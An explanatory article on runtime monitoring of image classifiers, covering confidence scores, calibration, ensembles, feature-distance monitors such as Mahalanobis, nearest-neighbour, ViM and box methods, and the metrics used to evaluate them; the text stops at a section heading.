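# Runtime monitoring of machine learning classifiers with confidence and out-of-distribution signals

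## What a runtime monitor does and how its effect is counted

A runtime monitor checks each output of a trained machine learning model during operation and decides whether the rest of the system may rely on it. It does not change the model. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, and much of it comes from work on self-driving cars, drones and aircraft, where one wrong label can cause an accident. The monitored model is called the base classifier.

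A model tested before release still needs a monitor. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) argue in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* that no test campaign can cover every unusual case, and that retraining a deployed model for each new kind of failure is impractical. They see monitors as a supplement to testing.

### What a classifier puts out

A neural network processes a picture in layers. The earlier layers turn pixels into features, which are lists of numbers that capture patterns in the picture. The last layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

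Suppose a classifier has three classes with logits 4, 2 and 1. The probability of the first class is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹), or 54.6 / 64.7, which is about 84%. This is the top class, which the system will use as its label, and its probability is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). If its logit rises from 4 to 5, the MSP rises to about 94%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) cite the exponential function's rapid growth as a reason networks so often produce high probabilities.

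Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on a test set of labelled inputs that were not used in training. An accuracy of 95% means that roughly 50 of the next 1,000 outputs will be wrong, provided the new inputs resemble the test set, but it does not identify which ones. In use, the system has no label to check an output against, because if it had one it would not need the classifier.

Wrong outputs don't reliably come with low softmax probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it mislabelled 4.96% of the test images. Its top probability on those mislabelled images averaged 80%. Correct outputs tended to get even higher values, so the softmax probability can help rank outputs from more to less suspect even when it is misleading as a literal probability. That ranking is often enough for a monitor.

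### From input to fallback

For each input, the monitor computes a monitor score, and a higher score means more reason to reject the classifier's output. If the score is above a fixed rejection threshold, the monitor rejects the output and the system uses a fallback. Otherwise, the output goes on to the rest of the system. An ideal monitor would reject exactly the wrong outputs, but building one would require knowing the right answer for every input.

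Some monitors use only the classifier's input, some use its internal features, and some use its output. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the consequences of this choice. A monitor that uses only the input can work with any classifier and can reject an input before the classifier runs. But it has no information about how the classifier processes the input, so it often misses weaknesses specific to that classifier. A monitor that uses the classifier's output can detect some of those weaknesses, but it is only as good as the confidence measure it takes from the classifier. The classifier and monitor can also be trained as a single model, but then any change to the monitor requires retraining the whole model.

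Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that most studies stop at raising a flag. The fallback, which is what the system does after a flag, gets less attention than the score. In practice the system may hand control to a human, brake, or recompute its answer from a backup sensor. None of these is safe in every situation. A human may need more time than the situation allows, and an emergency stop on a motorway is itself a hazard.

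*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, notes that detecting an anomaly achieves nothing if the response comes after safe intervention has become impossible. It therefore recommends that designers specify, for every condition they monitor, the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. It also recommends specifying what happens when the monitor itself fails, for instance through stale information or a flood of alerts.

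### The inputs a monitor is meant to catch

The most ordinary threat is an error on a familiar input. Even the best classifiers mislabel some pictures that look much like their training data.

New classes are a different problem. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a model that labels the parts of a street scene but has no class for dogs, so any label it gives a dog crossing the road is wrong.

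Conditions can also change while the classes stay the same. Fog, snow, darkness, blur, a defective camera or a different sensor change the image but not the objects in it. Sometimes the objects look different, as when a pedestrian detector trained on summer scenes is used on people in winter coats. Adversarial inputs are ones someone has modified on purpose to make the model fail, for example by painting black lines on a road so that the model detects a lane.

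Two terms group inputs differently from this list. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) input is one that the base classifier gets wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) introduced the OMS label in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They stress that it is relative to a particular model, so replacing the network changes the set of OMS inputs but not the training distribution. The dog is both OOD and OMS. A foggy picture that the classifier still labels correctly is only OOD, and a mislabelled picture of a familiar kind is only OMS.

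### Counting the effect on 1,000 inputs

In a hypothetical but plausible case, a classifier with 95% accuracy processes 1,000 inputs, and a monitor rejects 70% of the classifier's errors and 10% of its correct outputs.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Errors | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from these cells, and differ mainly in what they divide by.

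| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor recall | Errors rejected, as a share of all errors | 35 / 50 = 70% |
| False alarm rate | Correct outputs rejected, as a share of all correct outputs | 95 / 950 = 10% |
| Safety gain | Errors rejected, as a share of all inputs | 35 / 1,000 = 3.5% |
| Residual hazard | Errors accepted, as a share of all inputs | 15 / 1,000 = 1.5% |
| Availability cost | Correct outputs rejected, as a share of all inputs | 95 / 1,000 = 9.5% |
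| Coverage | Inputs accepted, as a share of all inputs | 870 / 1,000 = 87% |
| Selective risk | Errors accepted, as a share of inputs accepted | 15 / 870 = 1.7% |

The monitor cut the errors that reach the system from 50 to 15, but it also rejected 95 correct outputs. Only about one rejection in four was justified, even with a recall of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, because correct outputs outnumber errors here by nineteen to one.

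*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. Its general definitions use a safety value and a mission value for each situation, rather than errors. The mission value measures how well the system is doing its job. Safety gain is the average safety value with the monitor minus the average without it. Residual hazard is the average safety value a perfect classifier would achieve minus the average the monitored classifier achieves. Availability cost is the average mission value lost by adding the monitor.

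For a plain classifier, safety is 0 when the system accepts an error and 1 otherwise, and mission value is 0 when the monitor rejects a correct output and 1 otherwise. The averages then reduce to the shares in the table. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the classifier's error rate, here 3.5% + 1.5% = 5%. Dividing safety gain by the error rate gives monitor recall, and dividing availability cost by the accuracy gives the false alarm rate.

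These conversions are useful because even a monitor that rejects inputs at random can show a positive safety gain. If it rejected 130 of the 1,000 inputs, it would catch six or seven errors on average, for a safety gain of about 0.65%. Guerin and colleagues report a similar case, in an experiment meant to illustrate the measures rather than to produce a good monitor. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images that included copies with altered brightness. A monitor built on the classifier's own features had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. The classifier was therefore wrong on 32.5% of the images, and the monitor rejected about 23% of its errors and about 23% of its correct outputs, so random rejection at the same rate would have done as well.

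Coverage and selective risk belong to related research on classifiers that may abstain. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a classifier's full performance with a curve of selective risk against coverage, drawn by varying the threshold. In the example, accepting every input gives 100% coverage at 5% risk, and the monitor moves the system to 87% coverage at 1.7% risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways of choosing a point on the curve. One can maximize coverage while keeping risk below a set limit, or minimize risk while keeping coverage above a set level. These measures make the random monitor easy to spot, because its selective risk would stay at about 5%.

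Unlike the measures so far, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the threshold sits. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher monitor score than a randomly chosen correct output, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table records only which side of the threshold each score fell on, so it can bound the AUROC but not determine it. With 50 errors and 950 correct outputs, there are 47,500 pairs. In 35 × 855 of them (63%), only the error is above the threshold, so the pair is ranked correctly. In 15 × 95 (3%), only the correct output is above it, so the pair is ranked incorrectly. In the remaining pairs, both scores are on the same side, and ordering them would require the individual scores. The AUROC therefore lies between 0.63 and 0.97.

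The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it is handy for comparing scores, and Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted it for that reason. They also warn that it is not ideal when one group is far larger than the other. A monitor's AUROC does not reflect the nineteen-to-one ratio that produced the 95 lost outputs.

### From single outputs to whole systems

Published figures can be much worse than the invented ones. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects, in this case runways as seen from a landing aircraft. The detector made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. They put three monitors in series. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the intended operating conditions, the second compared simple image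 properties such as brightness with those of the training images, and the third examined the detector's internal values. Together the monitors achieved a safety gain of 9.7%, leaving a residual hazard of 10.5%, at an availability cost of 31.1%. This corresponds to a recall of 48% and a false alarm rate of 39%. Dario and colleagues judge the remaining availability too low for safety-critical use.

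Even these figures treat all errors alike. Guerin and colleagues object that for a road-sign classifier, mistaking a speed limit of 30 for one of 20 is far less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30. Their general definitions allow errors to be weighted by severity, but the weights have to come from an analysis of the particular system.

The gap is larger when one output affects what happens afterwards. The same study included 53 driving simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out in front of a car. The car had a pedestrian detector and a monitor that triggered an emergency stop whenever image contrast fell too low or detection boxes appeared implausibly. The monitor looked good when results were counted image by image, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065. But when results were counted by what happened to the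 car, it prevented half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80%. Much of the difference comes from the fallback, because a stop ended the car's progress for the rest of the run, and one early false alarm therefore removed availability in every frame that followed.

Rejection can reduce safety. In a drone-landing example from the same work, rejecting a good landing zone could leave the drone with no other safe place to land. The simple classification version of the measures does not measure that harm, because it counts every false alarm as lost availability.

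### Where the idea came from

Runtime monitoring comes partly from fault tolerance in dependable computing. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, list fault tolerance as one of four means to dependability, along with preventing, removing and forecasting faults. Designers who use it assume that some faults will remain and try to keep them from causing service failures. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, applied error detection and recovery to design flaws left in software as well as to hardware malfunctions. A classifier's mistakes are more like those design flaws, since they usually come from flaws that were present at release, not from something breaking later.

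The other root is classification with a reject option. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read characters damaged by poor printing, and looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. Hendrycks and Gimpel later worked on the problem for neural networks, using a single score, the MSP, to detect both errors and unfamiliar inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the MSP as a baseline that was not trivial for later methods to beat.

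## Confidence scores computed from the classifier's output

Besides the MSP, several other monitor scores can be computed from the classifier's logits. Most add very little computation, because the classifier already produces the logits. Schotschneider and colleagues consider such monitors particularly practical, since they need neither the training data nor access to the network's hidden layers.

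### Scores from a single pass

The table applies six scores to three invented outputs of a three-class classifier. z denotes the logits and p the softmax probabilities. As before, a higher score means more reason to reject.

| Score | Formula | Logits (5, 2, 1) | Logits (3, 0, −1) | Logits (5, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1 − largest p | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Margin | second-largest z − largest z | −3 | −3 | 0 |
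| Entropy | −Σ p log p | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| DOCTOR | (1 − Σ p²) / Σ p² | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| Maximum logit | −largest z | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(z) | −5.07 | −3.07 | −5.70 |

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. DOCTOR uses the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the softmax distribution match. A second version of DOCTOR uses (1 − MSP) / MSP, so it ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does.

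The first two outputs both have an MSP of about 0.94. Every logit in the second is 2 lower than in the first, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities are identical. The first four scores are therefore the same for both outputs, while energy and maximum logit differ. That difference may matter because, as *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) explains, using the maximum logit assumes that an unfamiliar input does not strongly activate any known class.

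In the third output two classes tie, so the label is little better than a coin flip. The first four scores rise sharply, but the maximum logit stays at −5. The energy falls to −5.70, which makes the tied output look safer than the clear one, because strong rival classes add to the sum inside the energy formula. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) explains that MSP and energy share a term for the top logit but have a second term with opposite signs, which lowers confidence in MSP and raises it in energy. In the paper's tests on unfamiliar inputs, energy worked best on a MobileNetV3, while the top logit alone worked best on a Swin Transformer.

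All six scores in the table are limited to the information in the logits. *CORE* (2026) points out that logits are weighted sums of the network's features, so they lose any information in the features that does not affect those sums. If an unfamiliar input produces confident logits, none of the six scores can detect it, though a distance computed from the features might. These scores often miss unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested many image classifiers with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. On average, the MSP also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones, and maximum logit, entropy and energy all accepted more than 60%.

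### ODIN

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", tries to widen the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs before it reads the MSP. It works in four steps:

1. Run the classifier and divide all the logits by a constant called the temperature.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of the top class.
3. Shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises this probability.
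4. Run the classifier on the altered picture, divide the logits by the temperature again, and take the MSP.

ODIN's perturbation is meant to affect familiar inputs more than unfamiliar ones, according to *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026). It requires a second pass through the network, plus a backward pass to compute the pixel effects. *Implemented Monitors*, the documentation for the Monitizer software library, lists a threshold as the only setting for MSP and maximum logit, but ODIN also needs a perturbation size.

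It is unclear whether ODIN's extra work improves detection. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) tried ODIN with a grid of temperatures and perturbation sizes, but the setting it lists beside the results is a temperature of 1 with no perturbation, which makes ODIN identical to the MSP. When the new images differed only mildly from the training data, ODIN and energy both had an AUROC of about 0.58 to 0.59, close to chance.

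### Which scores find the classifier's own errors

Energy and ODIN were designed for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The ranking of the scores looks different when the task is finding errors on familiar inputs. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared the scores on four convolutional networks and four image collections. They used networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and trained only a new last layer for each task. The table gives the AUROC for separating errors from correct outputs.

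| Score | Average of four collections | Photos of scenes | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.778 |
| Margin | 0.874 | 0.891 | 0.773 |
| Entropy | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.782 |
| Maximum logit | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.773 |
| Energy | 0.784 | 0.686 | 0.767 |

The three scores that depend on differences between logits perform almost equally well, and the two that depend on the logits' overall level perform much worse. Kalita and Singh attribute the energy score's poor performance to the training method, which leaves the scale of the logits uncalibrated. The tied output in the earlier example suggests another reason, since many ordinary errors occur when the classifier rates two classes almost equally. On retinal scans, where the classifiers were right only 62% to 65% of the time, the choice of score made little difference.

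They also tested DOCTOR on 14 networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, using images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. It scored 0.836, practically the same as the MSP (0.835) and entropy (0.837).

Confident errors are harder to find than these averages suggest. Among outputs with an MSP of at least 0.90, there were about 15 errors in 600 images per run, and the margin's AUROC was only 0.773.

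Despite these findings, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) remains a strong baseline. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) chose it as their baseline in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, citing a large 2023 study by Jaeger and colleagues that found it hard to beat. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) proposes a newer detector but still calls the MSP the canonical baseline for predicting failures.

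### Calibration

A confidence of 90% seems to mean that the output has a 90% chance of being correct. A classifier is calibrated if this holds on average, meaning that 90% of all outputs with 90% confidence are correct, and the same is true at every other confidence level.

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, set out the standard calculation, which sorts outputs into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, giving larger bins more weight. If a bin holds 200 outputs with an average confidence of 90%, and 170 of them are correct, its accuracy is 85% and its difference is 5 percentage points. Binning can understate miscalibration, because overconfident and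 underconfident outputs may cancel out within a bin.

Temperature scaling is the most common repair. As in ODIN, it divides every logit by the same constant T before the softmax, but it does not change the input. Developers choose T on labelled data held out from training. With logits (5, 2, 1), a temperature of 2 lowers the MSP from 94% to 74%. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

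A calibrated confidence score can still be useless to a monitor, which needs errors and correct outputs to have different scores. Calibration only requires that average accuracy at each level of confidence match that level. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and gives every output a confidence of 95% is perfectly calibrated, but its errors have the same score as its correct outputs, so the score's AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5.

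Temperature scaling does little to help with that. It can change which of two inputs has the higher MSP only when there are three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which an input with logits (−2, −3, −3) has an MSP of 0.576 and one with logits (0, −0.1, −3) has an MSP of 0.512. At a temperature of 3, the values become 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order. But they show that this takes a rather particular combination of logits, and they expect it to affect few inputs.

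Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), reports results for this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. The "ranking gap" in the table is the difference between the accuracy of the accepted outputs and the accuracy a perfect ranking would achieve, averaged over all coverage levels. Lower is better for both measures.

| Network | Measure | MSP | MSP with temperature scaling | Ensemble of five networks |
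|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| | Ranking gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| | Ranking gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| | Ranking gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed about 94% of the calibration error and about 1% of the ranking gap.

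Other calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all the confidences in a range with a single value, which creates ties that the monitor can only break at random. Vector scaling adjusts the logits of each class separately. Rabanser's thesis lists it among the methods that could improve the ranking, but Rabanser's paper with Papernot recommends against it, citing experiments in which it consistently lowered the AUROC.

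### Scores that need extra computation

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The monitor averages their softmax probabilities and takes the MSP of the average. Where the networks disagree, the average is spread over several classes and the confidence drops. Using an ensemble improved the ranking for all three architectures in the table above, by 16% to 24%. But training and running time grow in proportion to the number of networks, so an ensemble of five takes about five times as long to train and run as a single network.

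Ensembles that take less compute to train have had mixed results. Kalita and Singh trained five last layers on top of one shared network, and the AUROC rose only from 0.851 to 0.854, perhaps because all five used the same features. Rabanser saved copies of a network at intervals during a single training run. The score counts how often the earlier copies disagree with the final label, and gives more weight to disagreements late in training. On four image collections it did about as well as a deep ensemble. Ten saved copies were enough when the aim was to reject no more than 30% to 50% of inputs. This method avoids training more networks, but the monitor still has to run all ten copies on each input.

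Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and developers normally turn it off afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, and the monitor runs each input several times and measures how much the outputs vary. Each repetition requires an extra pass through the network. In Rabanser's comparison on four image collections, Monte Carlo dropout was no better than the plain MSP on any of them. On CIFAR-10, the ranking gap was 0.021 for Monte Carlo dropout, 0.019 for the MSP and 0.007 for a deep ensemble.

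Another approach changes the input instead of the network. Kalita and Singh made six slightly altered copies of each image, for instance by rotating it by two degrees or blurring it. They computed a consistency score from how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. This score had an average AUROC of 0.819, against 0.876 for the MSP, and made classification 7.9 to 15.2 times slower on a laptop graphics card. Averaging the predictions over copies worked better than measuring how much the predictions differed. On the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over flipped and slightly shifted copies reached 0.939, against 0.920 for the MSP, but on a different set of 13 networks it only matched the MSP.

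Finally, developers can train a second model to predict whether the base classifier is right. They run the classifier on labelled examples, mark each output as correct or wrong, and train the second model on those marks. ConfidNet, a well-known example from 2019, is a small network that attaches to the base classifier. Such a model can need little compute to run. Finding enough errors to train it on is difficult, because an accurate classifier makes few.

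Whether such a predictor can improve on the classifier's own confidence depends on the base classifier. Rabanser and Papernot argue that if no second model can predict the errors better than that confidence does, the confidence must already rank inputs about as well as possible. Kalita and Singh found little room for improvement on ordinary images. They fitted a simple statistical model that predicted correctness from the MSP and the margin. Adding the share of altered copies of an image that kept the same predicted label raised the model's AUROC by 0.001.

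On noisy images the consistency measures helped much more, with a gain of 0.13, but only when the predictor was trained on labelled examples of the same noise. When it was trained on other families of corruption, such as blur and weather effects, the gain was 0.002. When it was tested on blur after training on the other families, the consistency measures lowered the AUROC by 0.046. A learned predictor may therefore be least reliable under conditions its developers did not foresee.

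### Why the MSP is hard to beat

The MSP's continued use has a theoretical justification. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) proves that if the MSP of every input equals the true probability that the output is correct, no other score can detect more errors at the same false alarm rate. The margin is equally good if nearly all the probability lies on the top two classes.

The condition is much stricter than ordinary calibration, which only has to hold on average over all inputs with the same confidence. The classifier that reports 95% for everything meets the ordinary standard but fails this one, unless all its outputs are equally risky. Real networks don't meet the stricter condition exactly either, and the gains from deep ensembles show that their confidence scores can be improved. Still, the proof suggests why other scores can improve only a little on the confidence of a well-trained network.

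Kalita and Singh offer a more specific explanation for why altered copies add so little. They prove that an alteration can change the label only if the margin, the difference between the top two logits, is at most √2 times the distance the alteration moves the logits. The monitor already has the margin, so the copies can add information only if the logits move further for errors than for correct outputs with the same margin. On ordinary images they hardly did, and the distance moved separated errors from correct outputs with an AUROC of 0.515, so most of the extra computation went into measuring the margin again.

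This argument does not hold when something has corrupted the confidence itself. On noisy images, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. A score based on a single blurred copy of each image reached an AUROC of 0.878 on these images, compared with 0.753 for the margin, probably because blurring removes some of the noise that caused the error.

The MSP does even worse at detecting deliberate attacks. Kalita and Singh changed each pixel of an image by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, choosing the changes to make the classifier fail. The MSP had an AUROC of 0.37 at telling attacked images from clean ones, which is below chance because the attack makes the classifier very confident in a wrong class. The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83.

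An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it, but the attack then changes the classifier's label much less often. In a test with changes of up to 4/255, Kalita and Singh designed the attack both to change the label and to keep it stable across the altered copies. The consistency score's AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks changed the label, compared with 98% when the attack ignored the check. They did not test stronger attacks of this kind and do not claim that the check would withstand them.

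## Distance scores computed from the classifier's internal features

Some monitors compute their score from the features in an earlier layer, usually the second-to-last, instead of from the logits. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this layer produces a feature vector of 2,048 numbers for each picture. These numbers act as coordinates, so each picture is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. Pictures of the same class tend to lie close together.

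The last layer reduces these 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment that used such directions to produce images unlike anything in the training data. The classifier still labelled these images with high confidence.

Most feature-based monitors follow the same recipe:

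1. Run the trained classifier on its training inputs and record their feature vectors.
2. Fit a description of where those vectors lie.
3. In use, compute the new input's feature vector and score it by how badly it fits the description.

The classifier already computes the features and needs no retraining, but the developer needs the training data and access to the network's hidden layers. The methods below differ mainly in the second step.

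### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest description of a class is the average of its feature vectors. Euclidean distance to that average is a poor score because features vary much more in some directions than in others.

Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 9 along the first axis, a variance of 1 along the second, and no correlation between them. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared offset by the variance along its axis, which gives 3²/9 = 1 for the first point and 3²/1 = 9 for the second. The second point is much more unusual for this class because it is three standard deviations from the mean, while the first is only one.

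Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this idea to neural networks. They compute a mean μ_c for each class c and a single covariance matrix S for all classes, which records how the features vary and correlate around their class means. For an input with feature vector f, the squared distance to class c is

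d²(f, c) = (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

and the monitor score is the smallest of these distances over all classes. The formula requires inverting S, which is often impossible because some features are redundant. *Igeood* (2022) notes that implementations then use a substitute called the pseudo-inverse.

The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such clouds would give class probabilities of the same form as softmax. They also found that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as the classifier itself. This evidence is only indirect, however, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) ran a statistical test on the features of each class and found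 that they were not normally distributed.

Lee and colleagues refined the score in two ways. They shift the input slightly to reduce its distance to the nearest class, much as ODIN shifts it to raise the top probability. They also compute the distance at several layers and add the results using learned weights. They tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs and setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images.

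| Score | Unfamiliar images rejected |
|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 54.5% |
| Mahalanobis with shifted input | 92.3% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% |

Without the refinements, the Mahalanobis distance performed much worse than ODIN. The refinements add settings to choose, and the layer weights require validation examples of inputs that the monitor should reject.

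### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid assumptions about the shape of the classes by keeping the training features themselves. They first divide every feature vector by its length, so that only its direction matters. For a new input with normalized vector z, they compute the ordinary distance to every stored vector, sort the distances, and use the k-th smallest as the monitor score:

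r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

where z_(k) is the k-th nearest stored vector. They chose k on validation data, with 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Using a k above 1 means that one odd training picture cannot make a new input look familiar by itself.

Removing normalization raised the share of unfamiliar images accepted by about 61 percentage points. In the network tested, familiar images had longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, so without normalization two familiar images could be far apart even when their vectors pointed in similar directions.

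On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the standard method, the nearest-neighbour monitor accepted 54.7% of unfamiliar images, again with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The energy score accepted 58.4%, the MSP 67.0% and the Mahalanobis distance 87.4%. These figures are averages across types of image, and the rates varied widely between types. The nearest-neighbour monitor accepted only 10.9% of close-up textures but 78.2% of photos of places. The MSP accepted slightly fewer of the photos of places, at 74.0%.

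Changing the training method helped more than changing the score. Contrastive training pulls together the features of images in the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. With a network trained this way, the nearest-neighbour monitor accepted 38.5% of unfamiliar images. Only developers who can retrain the classifier can use this method.

### The ViM residual

ViM, short for "virtual-logit matching", combines features and logits. It assumes that training features mostly lie in a limited set of directions, so a vector that extends far outside them is suspicious. It works as follows:

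1. Find the directions in which the training features extend the most. These span the principal subspace. For networks with at least 2,048 features, *In or Out?* (2023) uses 1,000 directions.
2. For a new input, measure the length r of the part of its feature vector that lies outside this subspace. This is the residual.
3. Multiply r by a constant α, which is the average top logit on training images divided by their average residual. The result serves as the logit of an invented "unfamiliar" class.
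4. Add this virtual logit to the real ones and apply softmax. The probability of the invented class is the monitor score.

For real logits z, the formula is

ViM = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ exp(z))

If the average top logit is 5 and the average residual is 2, then α is 2.5. An input with logits (5, 2, 1) and a residual of 2 gets a virtual logit of 5 and a score of 0.48. If the residual is 4 and the logits stay the same, the virtual logit is 10 and the score rises to 0.99. A score based only on the logits would be the same for both inputs.

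Wang and colleagues show that ViM ranks inputs in the same order as αr − log Σ exp(z). The second term is the energy score, so ViM is the energy score plus a penalty for the residual. They included the logits because the residual alone contains no information about which class an input resembles. They think this explains the residual's weaker results on photos of plants and animals, where the differences between classes are subtle. On one large ImageNet network, ViM had an average AUROC of 0.909 for detecting unfamiliar images, compared with 0.866 for the best older score.

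### Boxes around the training features

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes the features of each class with a box, an idea borrowed from program analysis. The box is defined by the smallest and largest value of each feature among the training inputs of that class. The monitor accepts an output only if the new input's feature vector is inside a box for the predicted class.

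In their small example, a class has five training inputs with the feature vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The tightest box around these vectors runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first feature and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. The monitor would accept a new input at (0.03, 0.35) and reject one at (0.30, 0.35).

A single box can contain a lot of empty space, so Henzinger and colleagues group the vectors of each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. The score has only two values, inside and outside, so there is no threshold to adjust, but developers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms. Checking a box requires only two comparisons per feature.

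The monitor never rejects an input that helped to build its boxes. This is a problem if the classifier got that input wrong. A single outlier can also make a box much larger, because the box depends entirely on its most extreme members. Suppose the classifier in the example mislabels a sixth training input of the class, with features (0.30, 0.45), close to those of another class. Including it stretches the box to 0.30 on the first feature and 0.45 on the second, which makes its area about 11 times larger. The monitor would then accept an input at (0.25, 0.40) that the classifier wrongly assigned to this class.

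Few training inputs are misclassified, but they tend to be outliers. Guérin and colleagues used a ResNet-34 that mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and a two-dimensional projection of the features showed many of those images far from the compact clusters of their classes. They built box monitors without clustering, once from all the training inputs and once from only the correctly classified ones. They compared the two versions in 54 scenarios, combining two network architectures with 27 sets of new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks.

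| Box built from | Mean recall | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|
| All training inputs | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Correctly classified training inputs | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The gain in recall was small but consistent across scenarios (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). Precision, here the share of rejected outputs that were errors, fell by a statistically significant amount, but too little to show in the rounded averages. Removing the misclassified inputs takes almost no effort, so it seems worth doing even for two points of recall. Guérin and colleagues expect it to help other monitors too, but they tested it only on box monitors. The benefit may be smaller for monitors that use means and covariances, which depend less on single outliers.

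Henzinger and colleagues had left out misclassified inputs after experiments suggested that this reduced the number of misses. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) uses them instead. For each class, it builds one set of boxes from inputs correctly assigned to that class and another from inputs wrongly assigned to it.

### Typical ranges and activation patterns

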